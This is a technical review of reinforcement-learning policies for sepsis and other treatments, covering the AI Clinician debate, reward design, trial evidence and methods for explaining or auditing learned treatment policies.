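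The reward is a further weakness. When the researchers weighted every part of it except death equally, the program no longer found a policy that beat the doctors. The reward for survival also equates outcomes that few doctors would call equal. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns the same as one who dies there after 44 hours, because death deducts 20 (44 − 20 = 24).

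In May 2025, The Bottom Line concluded that the policy still needed prospective testing, and broadly favoured trying it with a doctor checking each decision. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor interviewed by CHEST Physician, thinks OVISS supports starting vasopressin earlier but doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than doctors. A trial of early against late vasopressin would test only whether starting earlier helps. To test the policy itself, researchers would have to compare it with a simple rule, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches a set dose. The policy did better than such rules in the old records, but that comparison is open to the same confounding.

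### The AI Clinician since 2018

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's advice affected doctors' prescriptions. Neither follow-up study used the system to treat patients, so neither shows whether it would improve survival.

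*From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, concludes that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reaches a similar conclusion about AI-guided fluid treatment and says that using it without supervision would require stronger evidence.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

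A randomised trial in Kenya, reported in 2026, shows why safety checks and agreement with experts can't replace measuring patient outcomes. It tested a language model that advised clinicians on treatment. The clinicians made better decisions, but the rate of treatment failure did not change significantly (2.2% against 2.0%).

This study did not test training on recovery, so it isn't evidence for or against reward-trained policies. It shows that an adviser can improve decisions, as judged by experts, without measurably benefiting patients. One possible reason is that most patients recover whatever advice their clinician gets. Failures are also so rare that detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group.

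### Why fast feedback makes testing easier

The first HeartSteps trial had 37 participants, but with up to five decisions a day for 42 days, it provided as many as 7,770 chances to compare sending a suggestion with sending nothing. Each participant also served as their own comparison, so lasting differences between people, such as fitness, could not distort the result. A sepsis trial records survival only once per patient, which is why the earlier comparison of fluids with a vasopressor required about 900 patients on each treatment.

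Risk matters as well as speed. Zhao points out that the rapid randomisation possible in phone programs would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

| Decision | First useful feedback | Likely cost of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Walking suggestion | Same day | Annoyance |
| Message about tablets | Within a day | Annoyance, or a missed dose |
| Length of a therapy session | Days | Slower progress, or wasted therapist time |
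| Insulin dose | Hours | Dangerously low or high blood sugar |
| Starting vasopressin | Hours for blood pressure, weeks for survival | Organ damage or death |

Insulin and vasopressin show that speed isn't enough. Both produce a measurable response within hours, but a bad dose can do serious harm.

Outcomes that can be measured quickly also tend to be proxies. Zhao observes that trials of phone programs often randomise people but measure an immediate response instead of lasting health, while studies of hospital treatment measure outcomes that matter but are mostly not randomised. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, a 2026 pilot study, for example, rewarded its system when patients completed their exercises and kept to the program. It did not reward a reduction in leakage, because symptoms changed too slowly and differed too much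 between patients.

Stroke rehabilitation in virtual reality is a more promising case, since the patient's own movements provide the feedback. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, identified eight studies that used reinforcement learning to adjust the difficulty of exercises. In one, the virtual space in which patients could train grew by 97% over 20 sessions. In another, patients kept their improvements in movement for at least 12 weeks. Reaching further in a game doesn't necessarily mean that a patient can dress herself, so the second result is better evidence of recovery.

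The chronic-pain trial avoided part of this problem by letting the system learn from daily reports and then judging it by patients' disability months later. Sepsis researchers could copy this design by training a policy on hourly measurements and counting survivors at 90 days in a trial. They would still need many patients, and doctors willing to follow the policy's advice when it differed from their own judgement.

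## Why is it hard to say what the policy is doing?

A doctor who asks why a system recommended a vasopressor could be asking any of four questions, and most explanations address only one. The way these policies learn also makes them harder to explain, because training rewards good outcomes whatever the reasons behind the choices, and the value of a treatment depends on later decisions not yet made.

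### Four questions in one

In the earlier example of a patient with low blood pressure, the value was 69 for fluids and 78 for a vasopressor. Her doctor could mean any of the following by asking "why?".

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which inputs changed this recommendation? | The fluid she has already had. With a litre less, the system would have recommended fluids. |
| Why did the vasopressor get a higher value than fluids? | Fluids stabilise more patients, but those who develop fluid overload do badly. |
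| What rule does the policy follow across patients? | It usually starts a vasopressor when pressure is still low after two litres of fluid. |
| Why would the treatment help her body? | It tightens her blood vessels, which raises her pressure without adding fluid that could leak into her lungs. |

All four answers could be true at once, but the doctor can't work out the others from any one of them. She could know that the patient's fluid total changed the recommendation without knowing what the system predicted would happen next. The two-litre rule might fit 95% of patients and be wrong about this one. The physiological answer is true of vasopressors in general, so it would sound just as convincing if the policy had picked the drug at random.

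That last problem affects some real designs. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026), a language model writes a rationale from the patient's state, retrieved medical context and the treatment the system has selected. The rationale may be medically sound, but it is written too late to have influenced the system's choice of treatment.

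*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) similarly criticizes explanations that list the facts a program was responding to. If a program is balancing a pole on a cart, "the pole was falling left" is a poor explanation for moving the cart unless it includes the goal of keeping the pole upright. "Her pressure was 58" is a poor explanation for giving a drug because it also leaves out what the drug was supposed to achieve.

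### Was the AI Clinician interpretable?

Komorowski and colleagues claimed in their 2018 abstract that the AI Clinician provides "individualized and clinically interpretable treatment decisions". As evidence, they trained *random forests*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from a patient's measurements whether they would get each drug. They did this once for the doctors' choices and once for the AI Clinician's, then ranked the measurements by how much they helped each prediction. They concluded from these rankings that the system relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements.

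Jeter and colleagues called this analysis "misleading at best". One of their three objections was that the rankings explain only why the AI's decisions differ from the doctors'. They imagined a policy that copies doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The ranking would point to those illnesses but would not explain why the other patients got their treatments.

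They also said that the rankings for the doctors and the AI should have been almost identical, and blamed the differences on randomness in the forests. Finally, they said that a ranking across all patients and times can't explain an individual dose.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the imaginary policy supports their method, because the ranking would identify exactly the inputs that drive that policy's decisions. They said the two rankings should differ because the AI and the doctors sometimes make different choices. But they agreed that the method "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient", and said they would welcome better methods.

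Komorowski and colleagues are right about the difference between the rankings. Two forests trained to predict different decisions need not produce the same ranking, although refitting each one several times would show how much of the difference was chance. Jeter and colleagues are right about individual patients. This matters more because the abstract had promised decisions that were both individualised and interpretable, and a doctor needs a reason that applies to the patient being treated.

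The ranking also covers only whether the system would give a drug, not the dose, and it doesn't show whether a high value of an input makes treatment more or less likely. A policy that gives vasopressors to everyone with a blood pressure below 65 mmHg would produce the same ranking as one that gives them to everyone above 65, with blood pressure at the top. The second policy would be dangerous, so a sensible ranking doesn't show that the system uses its inputs well.

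### States without clinical names

The AI Clinician did not use the forests to choose a treatment. It compared a patient's measurements with the centres of its 750 clusters, found the nearest one and looked up the treatment for that cluster in a table. Anyone with the table can follow each step, but the system is still hard to explain.

The policy is hard to explain because the rows of its table have numbers instead of diagnoses. Jeter and colleagues use the example of a patient in "state 517". A doctor could look up the average measurements for that state, but a state with an average pressure of 68 might include one patient at 55 and another at 80. Both get the same recommendation even though the average doesn't describe either of them.

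Neural networks avoid these rigid groups by converting a patient's measurements into hundreds of internal numbers. These are harder to interpret because training doesn't require any of them to stand for a condition a doctor would recognise, such as fluid overload.

### Right answers for unknown reasons

If a patient survives, the system receives the same reward whether it based its recommendation on her failing circulation or on something that tends to accompany it. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates this with ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark consisting of a table of states and transition probabilities built from about 17,000 patient records. Because the benchmark treats this table as a complete description of the environment, Gross could calculate survival within it exactly, without off-policy evaluation. Survival ranges from 63.3%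 under the worst possible policy to 87.51% under the best.

Gross trained a neural network to copy the best policy, then refined it with reinforcement learning, replacing any inferior choice with an optimal one during training. The finished policy reached the maximum of 87.51%. But when Gross tested the policy's 47 inputs, the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours mattered most in 93.4% of states. Removing that input also reduced survival more than removing any other.

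Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, it might fail in a hospital where doctors give fluid differently.

A more innocent possibility is that the network used the fluid dose as a convenient way to tell the states apart, since recent fluid is medically relevant and each state in this benchmark has one fixed set of average measurements. Either way, the perfect survival score did not show how heavily the policy relied on a single input.

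The amount of fluid a patient received also reflects what her doctors decided, which makes its importance ambiguous. Laboratory tests can have the same problem. Suppose doctors order a lactate test at 3 a.m. only when a patient looks worse, and the state includes whether she had one. Having the test could then predict death even when the result is normal, because it reflects a doctor's worry. A policy might learn to treat tested patients more aggressively, and lactate would rank near the top of its inputs, which would look like sound physiology. If the hospital then started testing everyone at 3 a.m., having the test would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried, and the policy's recommendations could become worse.

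Even two policies that always recommend the same treatments can rely on different inputs. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several neural networks to copy the same set of optimal decisions, varying only their random starting points. They then checked which networks behaved identically in every situation that could arise, and found that the inputs' order of importance still differed among some of those networks.

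These experiments weren't medical, but the result limits what any input ranking can show. A ranking describes one trained network, and retraining could change the ranking without changing any recommendations.

### What a value leaves out

A Q-value reduces a patient's possible futures to one number. With no discounting, a value of 78 means that 89% of patients survive, but different futures can produce the same value.

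| | Stable after four hours | Not stable after four hours | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% of patients, of whom 95% survive | 40% of patients, of whom 80% survive | 89% |
| Treatment B | 80% of patients, of whom 95% survive | 20% of patients, of whom 65% survive | 89% |

The value is 78 in both cases, but a doctor would want to know which to expect, because a patient who fails to stabilise on treatment B is in much more danger.

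Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that if several policies are equally good, nobody can work out from the values alone which future a program's estimate was based on. They conclude that developers have to record the expected futures during training, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

The proof matters less for the AI Clinician than for most later systems. Its table of transition probabilities shows the states expected to follow each treatment, so researchers can work out why one treatment received a higher value than another. Their explanation would describe the table, which may be wrong about real patients. A neural network trained by Q-learning has no such table.

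A value also assumes that the policy will make all the later decisions. In the earlier example, the vasopressor's value of 78 depended on 80% survival among patients whose pressure stayed low. Suppose the policy's later choices would achieve that rate, but the doctors' usual care would achieve only 65%. If the doctors follow the system for one dose and then return to their usual care, the vasopressor has a value of 66, and fluids, at 69, would have been better. The vasopressor's higher value is therefore an incomplete reason to choose it unless the doctor also knows what later treatment that value assumes.

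Small departures can add up in the same way. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes offering doctors a set of nearly equivalent treatments instead of a single recommendation. It points out that each option is compared with the best one on the assumption that every later choice will be perfect, so repeatedly choosing options that look nearly as good can still lead to a much worse result. If the best policy gives a 90% chance of survival and doctors choose an option that looks 5% worse at each of 13 steps, survival could fall to 0.9 × 0.95¹³, or about 46%, in the worst case.

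### When there is no good reason for the choice

Sometimes one treatment ranks above another only by chance. Suppose 42 of 50 patients in one state survived when given a vasopressor (84%), and 32 of 40 survived when given fluids (80%). The system recommends the vasopressor, but the margin of error on that four-point difference is about 16 points. A truthful answer to "why not fluids?" would be that the records don't show which treatment is better. Many of the AI Clinician's estimates rested on fewer patients than in this example.

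An explanation method applied to this recommendation would still produce an answer, for example that the patient's lactate was the deciding factor. That answer could describe the calculation accurately and still give the doctor no reason to choose the vasopressor.

More data would not always identify a single best policy. Tang and colleagues argue that when the reward is survival, many treatments that differ in other ways become nearly equivalent. Two doses might keep the same number of patients alive while the larger one causes more side effects, and a survival reward would not favor the smaller. Policies with quite different recommendations can then achieve similar scores. This may partly explain why Gottesman and colleagues got such different recommendations when they regrouped the same patients. If so, a doctor who asks what rule the policy follows will get an answer that depends on which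 of several policies with similar scores the developers happened to keep.

### Are risk scores and doctors any easier to explain?

Several of these problems also affect ordinary predictive models. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes how models that predict about equally well can rely on different inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A risk score can also treat a 3 a.m. lactate test as a sign of danger. This may improve the prediction, because the test reflects the doctor's worry, which is real information about the patient. It becomes a problem when a system uses the same signal to choose a treatment.

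Doctors can't always explain themselves either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently explained their choices but failed to identify what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but when asked, they denied that its position had mattered.

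A doctor's decision can also be hard to explain from the records alone. Jeter and colleagues' rebuilt version left one patient's low blood pressure untreated, but that patient's doctors also tolerated a very low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues could only suggest that something outside the records explained the doctors' decision.

But a colleague could have asked those doctors at the time what they expected to happen, what would change their minds and whether they would do the same for a patient with a weak heart. Their answers might have been partly rationalisation, but they would have included predictions that the next few hours could prove wrong. A policy's recommendation alone includes no such predictions.

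Delayed reward widens the difference between a learned policy and a risk score. If a score gives 100 patients a 35% risk of death under usual care, a hospital can check whether about 35 of them die. It can't do the same for the estimated value of a treatment plan that doctors haven't followed. A risk score is also fitted to recorded deaths, whereas Q-learning bases the value of Monday's dose partly on a chain of its own estimates for later in the week.

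Perera and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for measuring how much each input contributed to a model's output, struggle to capture reasons that extend over a series of decisions. Applied to Monday's recommendation, they could show that blood pressure mattered on Monday, but not that the recommendation depended on an estimate of how the patient would do if her pressure was still low on Tuesday.

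A policy's choices are much easier to explain when feedback is immediate. The simple bandit that chose between two reminder messages favoured the one that had worked more often so far. Anyone can check its tallies, and its choice doesn't depend on what the programme will send next week.

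## What do explanation methods reveal about a treatment policy?

Explanation methods can show which inputs affect a recommendation, approximate the policy with a simpler rule, or identify the patients who account for a high score. So far, they have been most useful for finding faults. When researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician and reviewed two of its patients in detail, they found that it predicted survival for a man dying of lung cancer, and that it predicted patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors.

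### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for a program's output. The best-known version uses the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are inputs such as blood pressure and age. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

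where n is the number of inputs, C is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |C| is the size of that group, and v(C) is the output when the program knows only the inputs in C. The sum runs over all such groups. The factorials make the result an average over every order in which the program could learn the inputs.

Suppose a system estimates the value of giving a vasopressor from two inputs, blood pressure and the patient's fluid total. The estimate is 60 with neither input, 70 with blood pressure alone, 64 with the fluid total alone, and 78 with both. Blood pressure adds 10 if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12. The fluid total adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6. The two Shapley values add up to 18, the whole rise from 60 to 78.

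Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four fairness conditions, one of which is that an input that never changes the output gets nothing. But a fair division of the wrong quantity can still mislead. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) demonstrates this with a grid of four squares where the best move is always north. The program's expected return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. On a bottom square, the program's vertical position has a Shapley value of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But the program would go north anyway, so knowing this position doesn't affect its performance.

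The same thing can happen with a treatment's Q-value. If older patients die more often, an explanation method will attribute a large share of the value to age even when the policy treats old and young patients alike. A doctor might conclude that the system had adjusted the dose for age, when that share reflects only the patient's prognosis.

Attribution can also miss inputs that matter. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the program had to block a line because the opponent had two marks in it. All nine squares still had a Shapley value of zero, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so the predicted return never changes.

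Researchers can apply the formula to the policy's choice instead of the value to see which inputs affected the recommendation. But an input can determine a choice without affecting the result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a driver who turns left because of a road sign when both routes are equally short. They propose a third version, which measures how much the actual return changes when the program has to act without an input. In the grid, this version correctly assigns zero to every input.

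*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) argues that earlier uses of Shapley values left these outcomes unexplained. The paper's version would be difficult to apply to sepsis because a hospital would have to estimate how patients would fare under a policy without access to their blood pressure. That brings back the problems of off-policy evaluation.

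Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A sepsis system with 47 inputs has more than 140 trillion possible groups of them. SHAP estimates the values by filling in missing inputs with other patients' data, as if the inputs were independent. It could therefore combine a systolic pressure of 80 with a mean pressure of 95, which no patient can have, and the network's output for this impossible combination would count towards the explanation.

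*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) used a simpler method, *permutation importance*, which shuffles one input among patients and measures how much the results change. Systolic blood pressure, blood acidity, sodium and a measure of clotting were among the most influential inputs. All are medically plausible, but they can also indicate how ill a patient is. If the shuffling changed the predicted value and not the recommended dose, the ranking may mostly show what predicts survival.

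### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A *decision tree* asks a series of questions, such as whether mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, and ends in a recommendation. Many clinical guidelines have this form. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER, a method for copying a neural network's policy into a tree:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record its choice in each state.
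2. Draw a sample of these records, favouring states where a wrong choice would be costly.
3. Train a tree to reproduce the network's choices in the sample.
4. Run the tree in the simulator and record what the network would have chosen in each state the tree reaches.
5. Add the new records to the old ones and repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 is needed because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn what to do there. The sampling in step 2 gives each state a weight of

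V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy. In the earlier choice between fluids and a vasopressor, the weight is 78 − 69, or 9. For a patient whose best treatment has a value of 80 and whose worst has a value of −40, it is 120, so her state would appear in the sample about 13 times as often. A small tree can ask only a few questions, and the weighting reserves them for the patients who would suffer most from a mistake.

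The simplest measure of a copy's *fidelity* is how often it makes the same choice as the original, but this isn't enough, as a hypothetical comparison shows.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the network's, out of 1,000 | 980 | 900 |
| Value lost at each mismatch | 30 | 1 |
| Total value lost | 600 | 100 |

Tree A matches more often but is the worse copy. Bastani and colleagues prove that this discrepancy can be extreme by constructing a problem in which one policy departs from the best one at a single step and receives no reward, while another departs at almost every step and receives nearly the maximum. They prefer to measure the value lost in the states the copy reaches, which adds up exactly to the difference in return. For a sepsis policy, that calculation would rely on the network's own Q-values, so a tree could score well on this measure even if those values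 are wrong about patients.

VIPER's trees were much smaller than those from an unweighted method. Both methods achieved a perfect score on the video game Pong, but VIPER's tree had 769 nodes (questions and end points) and the other had 7,967. The developers wanted trees that a computer could check for safety. A tree with 769 nodes is small enough for that, but too large for a doctor to understand at the bedside. Cutting it down can make it perform worse. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that copies perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the original policy well.

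A copy can also introduce new faults. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree copied from a network played perfectly in 50 trials. A formal check then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered and could miss it. The original network did not fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top. Being able to make such repairs would help a hospital that used the tree to choose treatments. But if the hospital used the network and showed doctors the tree only as an explanation, the doctors could worry about faults that were only in the tree and overlook faults in the network.

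Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on games and control tasks, not on patient data. A clinical version would need simulated patients for step 4, and researchers would know its fidelity only for the situations the simulator produced.

### Policies that doctors can read from the start

If the policy is a short decision tree, doctors can read it directly instead of relying on a simpler copy. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) trains such a tree on doctors' decisions. The tree starts with one question, and the program adds another only if that improves predictions for patients it didn't train on. During training, each question combines all the measurements into a probability of taking each branch. To make the tree readable, the researchers keep only the measurement with the largest weight in each question and turn it into a simple threshold. The version doctors read may therefore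 behave a little differently from the trained one.

The tree also keeps a running summary of the patient's history and predicts her next measurements, which gives some idea of what the doctors expected a treatment to do.

Pace and colleagues applied POETREE to antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients and to brain scans for 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study. They also simulated 1,000 patients whose doctors followed a known rule. The doctors treated anyone who had tested positive at any of the last three time steps and ignored ten irrelevant measurements. They report that POETREE reproduced and explained decisions better than existing methods. They surveyed only five clinicians to judge how understandable the models were.

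POETREE doesn't use a reward, so it describes what doctors do without estimating whether something else would work better. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) turn this kind of description into recommendations. They fit a tree to doctors' decisions, sorting patients into groups that doctors treated similarly, and recommend the most common treatment in each group. Another version recommends whichever of the two or three most common treatments was followed by the best average outcome.

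They used weighted importance sampling and the usual ±100 reward for survival in sepsis to compare these policies with four trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data.

| Sepsis policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
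| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 2 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 2 |

The readable policy scored about 15 points lower than deep Q-learning, but random treatment scored highest. The comparison therefore can't show that reinforcement learning improves treatment or that making a policy readable makes it worse. The score of 74.1 is also uncertain, since the middle half of its estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9.

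The evidence is better for rheumatoid arthritis, where 1,565 patients and their doctors chose among eight kinds of treatment. The most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the learned policies. It was associated with a disease-activity score about 1.8 points lower than under the doctors' choices, on a scale where scores above 10 indicate moderate or high activity. Standardising care might explain the difference, but patients who received the usual treatment may also have had more straightforward disease. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences could bias the results, especially for the version that uses outcomes.

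They also measured how well each model predicted doctors' choices, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In sepsis, a single tree scored 86.9 and a neural network 88.1. In arthritis, the best tree-based model scored 94.9 and the network 91.8. The more readable models therefore predicted doctors' choices about as well as the networks or better, though this doesn't show that those choices were good.

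### Finding the records behind a score

Instead of explaining the policy, researchers can ask which patients account for its score. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, remove one recorded step at a time and calculate how much the estimated value changes:

influence = |score without the step − score with it| ÷ |score with it|

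If removing a step lowers the score from 50 to 46, that step's influence is 8%. The researchers flag any step above 5% for a clinician to review. Their formulas calculate each step's influence exactly, without repeating the whole evaluation thousands of times.

They tested the method on patients with dangerously low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The policy recommended the treatment doctors had most often given in the 50 most similar situations. The test data contained 6,863 steps from 346 patients. The method flagged six steps, and the article discusses two of the six in detail.

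One step, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp fall in blood pressure that doctors had apparently left untreated. An intensive-care doctor saw from the surrounding records that the patient was alert and producing normal amounts of urine, and concluded that the reading was either a mistake or a brief, harmless dip. When the team replaced the reading with the patient's last normal pressure, 80 mmHg, the step lost its unusual influence.

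In the other, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly got worse, but treatment didn't begin until the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. The excess influence again disappeared when two fluid treatments were moved one step earlier.

These corrections are plausible, but nobody could confirm them from the records. If reviewers correct only the data that surprise them, they may also move the score towards what they already believe.

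Gottesman and colleagues also tested the method on simulated cancer patients, for whom they could calculate the policy's true value.

| Data | Error in the estimated score | Steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Enough relevant records | Under 1% | None |
| Too few relevant records | 38% | A course ending where no similar patient had received the recommended treatment |
| Some variation in response | 8% | Several typical responses |
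| Extreme outliers | 23% | The outliers |

The method gave a useful warning in both cases with large errors. The researchers assumed that a clinician would accept the typical responses and reject the outliers, but did not test this with real reviewers.

A flaw that affects all the records would be harder to catch. Misaligned time windows, for example, could inflate a score without giving any single step much influence. Which patients are most influential also depends on the evaluation method. When the team scored the same simulated patients with three kinds of importance sampling, each kind produced a different top five.

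### Reviewing the policy's strangest predictions

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for surprising behaviour. They searched for recommendations much more aggressive than usual care, and for patients who the model predicted would have done far better under its policy than they did. For each chosen patient, they simulated five courses of treatment and compared them with the medical notes.

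One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors treating patients in her state most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which the reviewers thought would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In the simulations, her blood pressure hardly changed after the vasopressor, although these drugs work within half an hour. Two of the five simulated courses ended within four hours.

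The recommendation was based on only six patients in that state who had received the treatment, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the two treatments were equally good, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived. The AI Clinician excluded only treatments given fewer than five times, so this one narrowly qualified.

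The other patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations he was alive at 90 days, and the only treatment the policy controlled was restricted fluids and vasopressors. The reviewers did not find this credible, because neither would have treated the tumour.

Ji and colleagues then checked whether these were isolated cases. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still on a vasopressor at the last step, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

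Ji and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way the AI Clinician's data end. The code cuts off long stays after 20 steps and then immediately adds the 90-day outcome, as if the patient had left at that moment. The model isn't told which step a patient has reached, so it learns that someone who is still critically ill might leave at any time. Komorowski and colleagues had compared the average length of simulated and real courses, but Ji and colleagues point out that an average can hide this problem, which is clear from the full distribution of lengths.

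This is the strongest clinical result from any of these methods, because the case reviews revealed a specific fault that the team could confirm across the whole dataset. But the reviews don't provide a way to recognise a good policy. A treatment that was better than usual care would also look surprising, and reviewers who knew how the patient had fared might reject it too quickly.

### Asking what would have happened to this patient

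An ordinary simulation starts from a patient's condition and draws new random events. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, try to keep the patient's luck the same and change only the treatment. In their model, a patient moves to whichever state j has the largest

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of that state after the treatment and gⱼ is a random number that represents luck. The program draws random numbers that fit what actually happened, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those for the policy's treatment. Repeating this at each step produces a "what if" course that clinicians can compare with the patient's notes.

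Oberst and Sontag tested the method on simulated sepsis patients. They report that it exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that off-policy evaluation had overrated.

Data can't show which account of luck is right. Suppose 80 of 100 patients survive with a drug and 60 of 100 survive without it. Two quite different explanations fit these figures.

| | Drug never harms anyone | Drug helps some and harms others |
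|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 60 | 40 |
| Survive only with the drug | 20 | 40 |
| Survive only without the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 0 |

If a patient took the drug and survived, the chance that she would have died without it is 25% under the first explanation and 50% under the second. Even a perfect randomised trial couldn't distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. Oberst and Sontag's model assumes the first explanation and, more generally, that changing the treatment never moves a patient to an outcome that the change made relatively less likely. They say that no data can test such an assumption.

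The later paper *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) trains the model of chance to reduce the variance of estimated treatment effects, and tests it on 20,000 simulated courses of sepsis. Estimates that vary less are easier to work with, but they aren't necessarily closer to what would have happened.

### States from which patients can't recover

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) addresses the narrower question of which treatments to avoid, rather than which is best. A *dead end* is a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. The paper's system uses one neural network to summarise the patient's condition and two more to identify and confirm dead ends. It warns against treatments likely to lead to a dead end, and the greater that likelihood, the more often a policy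 should avoid the treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues report finding dead ends among real patients with sepsis, and differences between the treatments their method classified as safe and those doctors gave. A warning of this kind could be easier for a doctor to act on than a ranking of 25 doses.

But the records can't prove that nothing would have saved a patient. If doctors usually stop treatment when patients reach a certain condition, nearly all of those patients will die, and the condition will look like a dead end even if some could have recovered. A hospital that relied on this label might stop treating similar patients sooner, and the additional deaths would seem to confirm the label.

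### Changing one measurement and running the policy again

Anyone with access to a treatment policy's program can easily find out what it would have recommended for a slightly different patient by changing an input and running it again. However, we cannot know how a patient would have done on another treatment.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) uses this approach to audit two sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III, MedDT and HCT-RL. Ren and Liao change patients' measurements and compare each policy's response with what sepsis guidelines would suggest. MedDT lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, while HCT-RL responded consistently with the guidelines.

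Ren and Liao suspect that policies can learn such behaviour from patients who were moving to comfort care. These patients' lactate was rising while doctors withdrew treatment, so a program that imitates the records may learn to withdraw treatment from anyone whose lactate rises. Ren and Liao argue that fitted Q-evaluation can't detect this.

The audit takes few resources and gives a clear result about the program, but the paper's abstract reports no figures for how often or how strongly MedDT reduced the dose. The audit also can't catch errors that nobody thought to test for. Raising lactate alone may produce a patient profile that rarely occurs, in which case an odd response might never matter in practice.

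### Would these methods catch a planted fault?

The fairest way to compare explanation methods would be to put a known fault into a clinical policy and see which methods reveal it. Researchers could deliberately misalign the time windows, or train a policy to rely on whether a patient had a blood test at 3 a.m., then ask reviewers who hadn't been told about the fault to look for problems using each method.

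The grid, the simulated cancer patients and POETREE's known treatment rule are steps in this direction, but all are simpler than hospital records. In the studies of real patients, the researchers did not know the faults in advance, so they could not tell how many they had missed.

### Which of the doctor's questions do they answer?

The methods address different meanings of "why?", so a hospital would need several of them.

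| Doctor's question | Methods that help |
|---|---|
| Which inputs changed this recommendation? | Attribution applied to the policy's choice, changing an input and running the policy again, or following the path through a readable tree |
| Why did this treatment get a higher value? | Influential records, simulated courses and warnings about dead ends |
| What rule does the policy follow across patients? | A readable tree, or a copied tree if its fidelity is high |
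| Why would the treatment help her body? | None of them |

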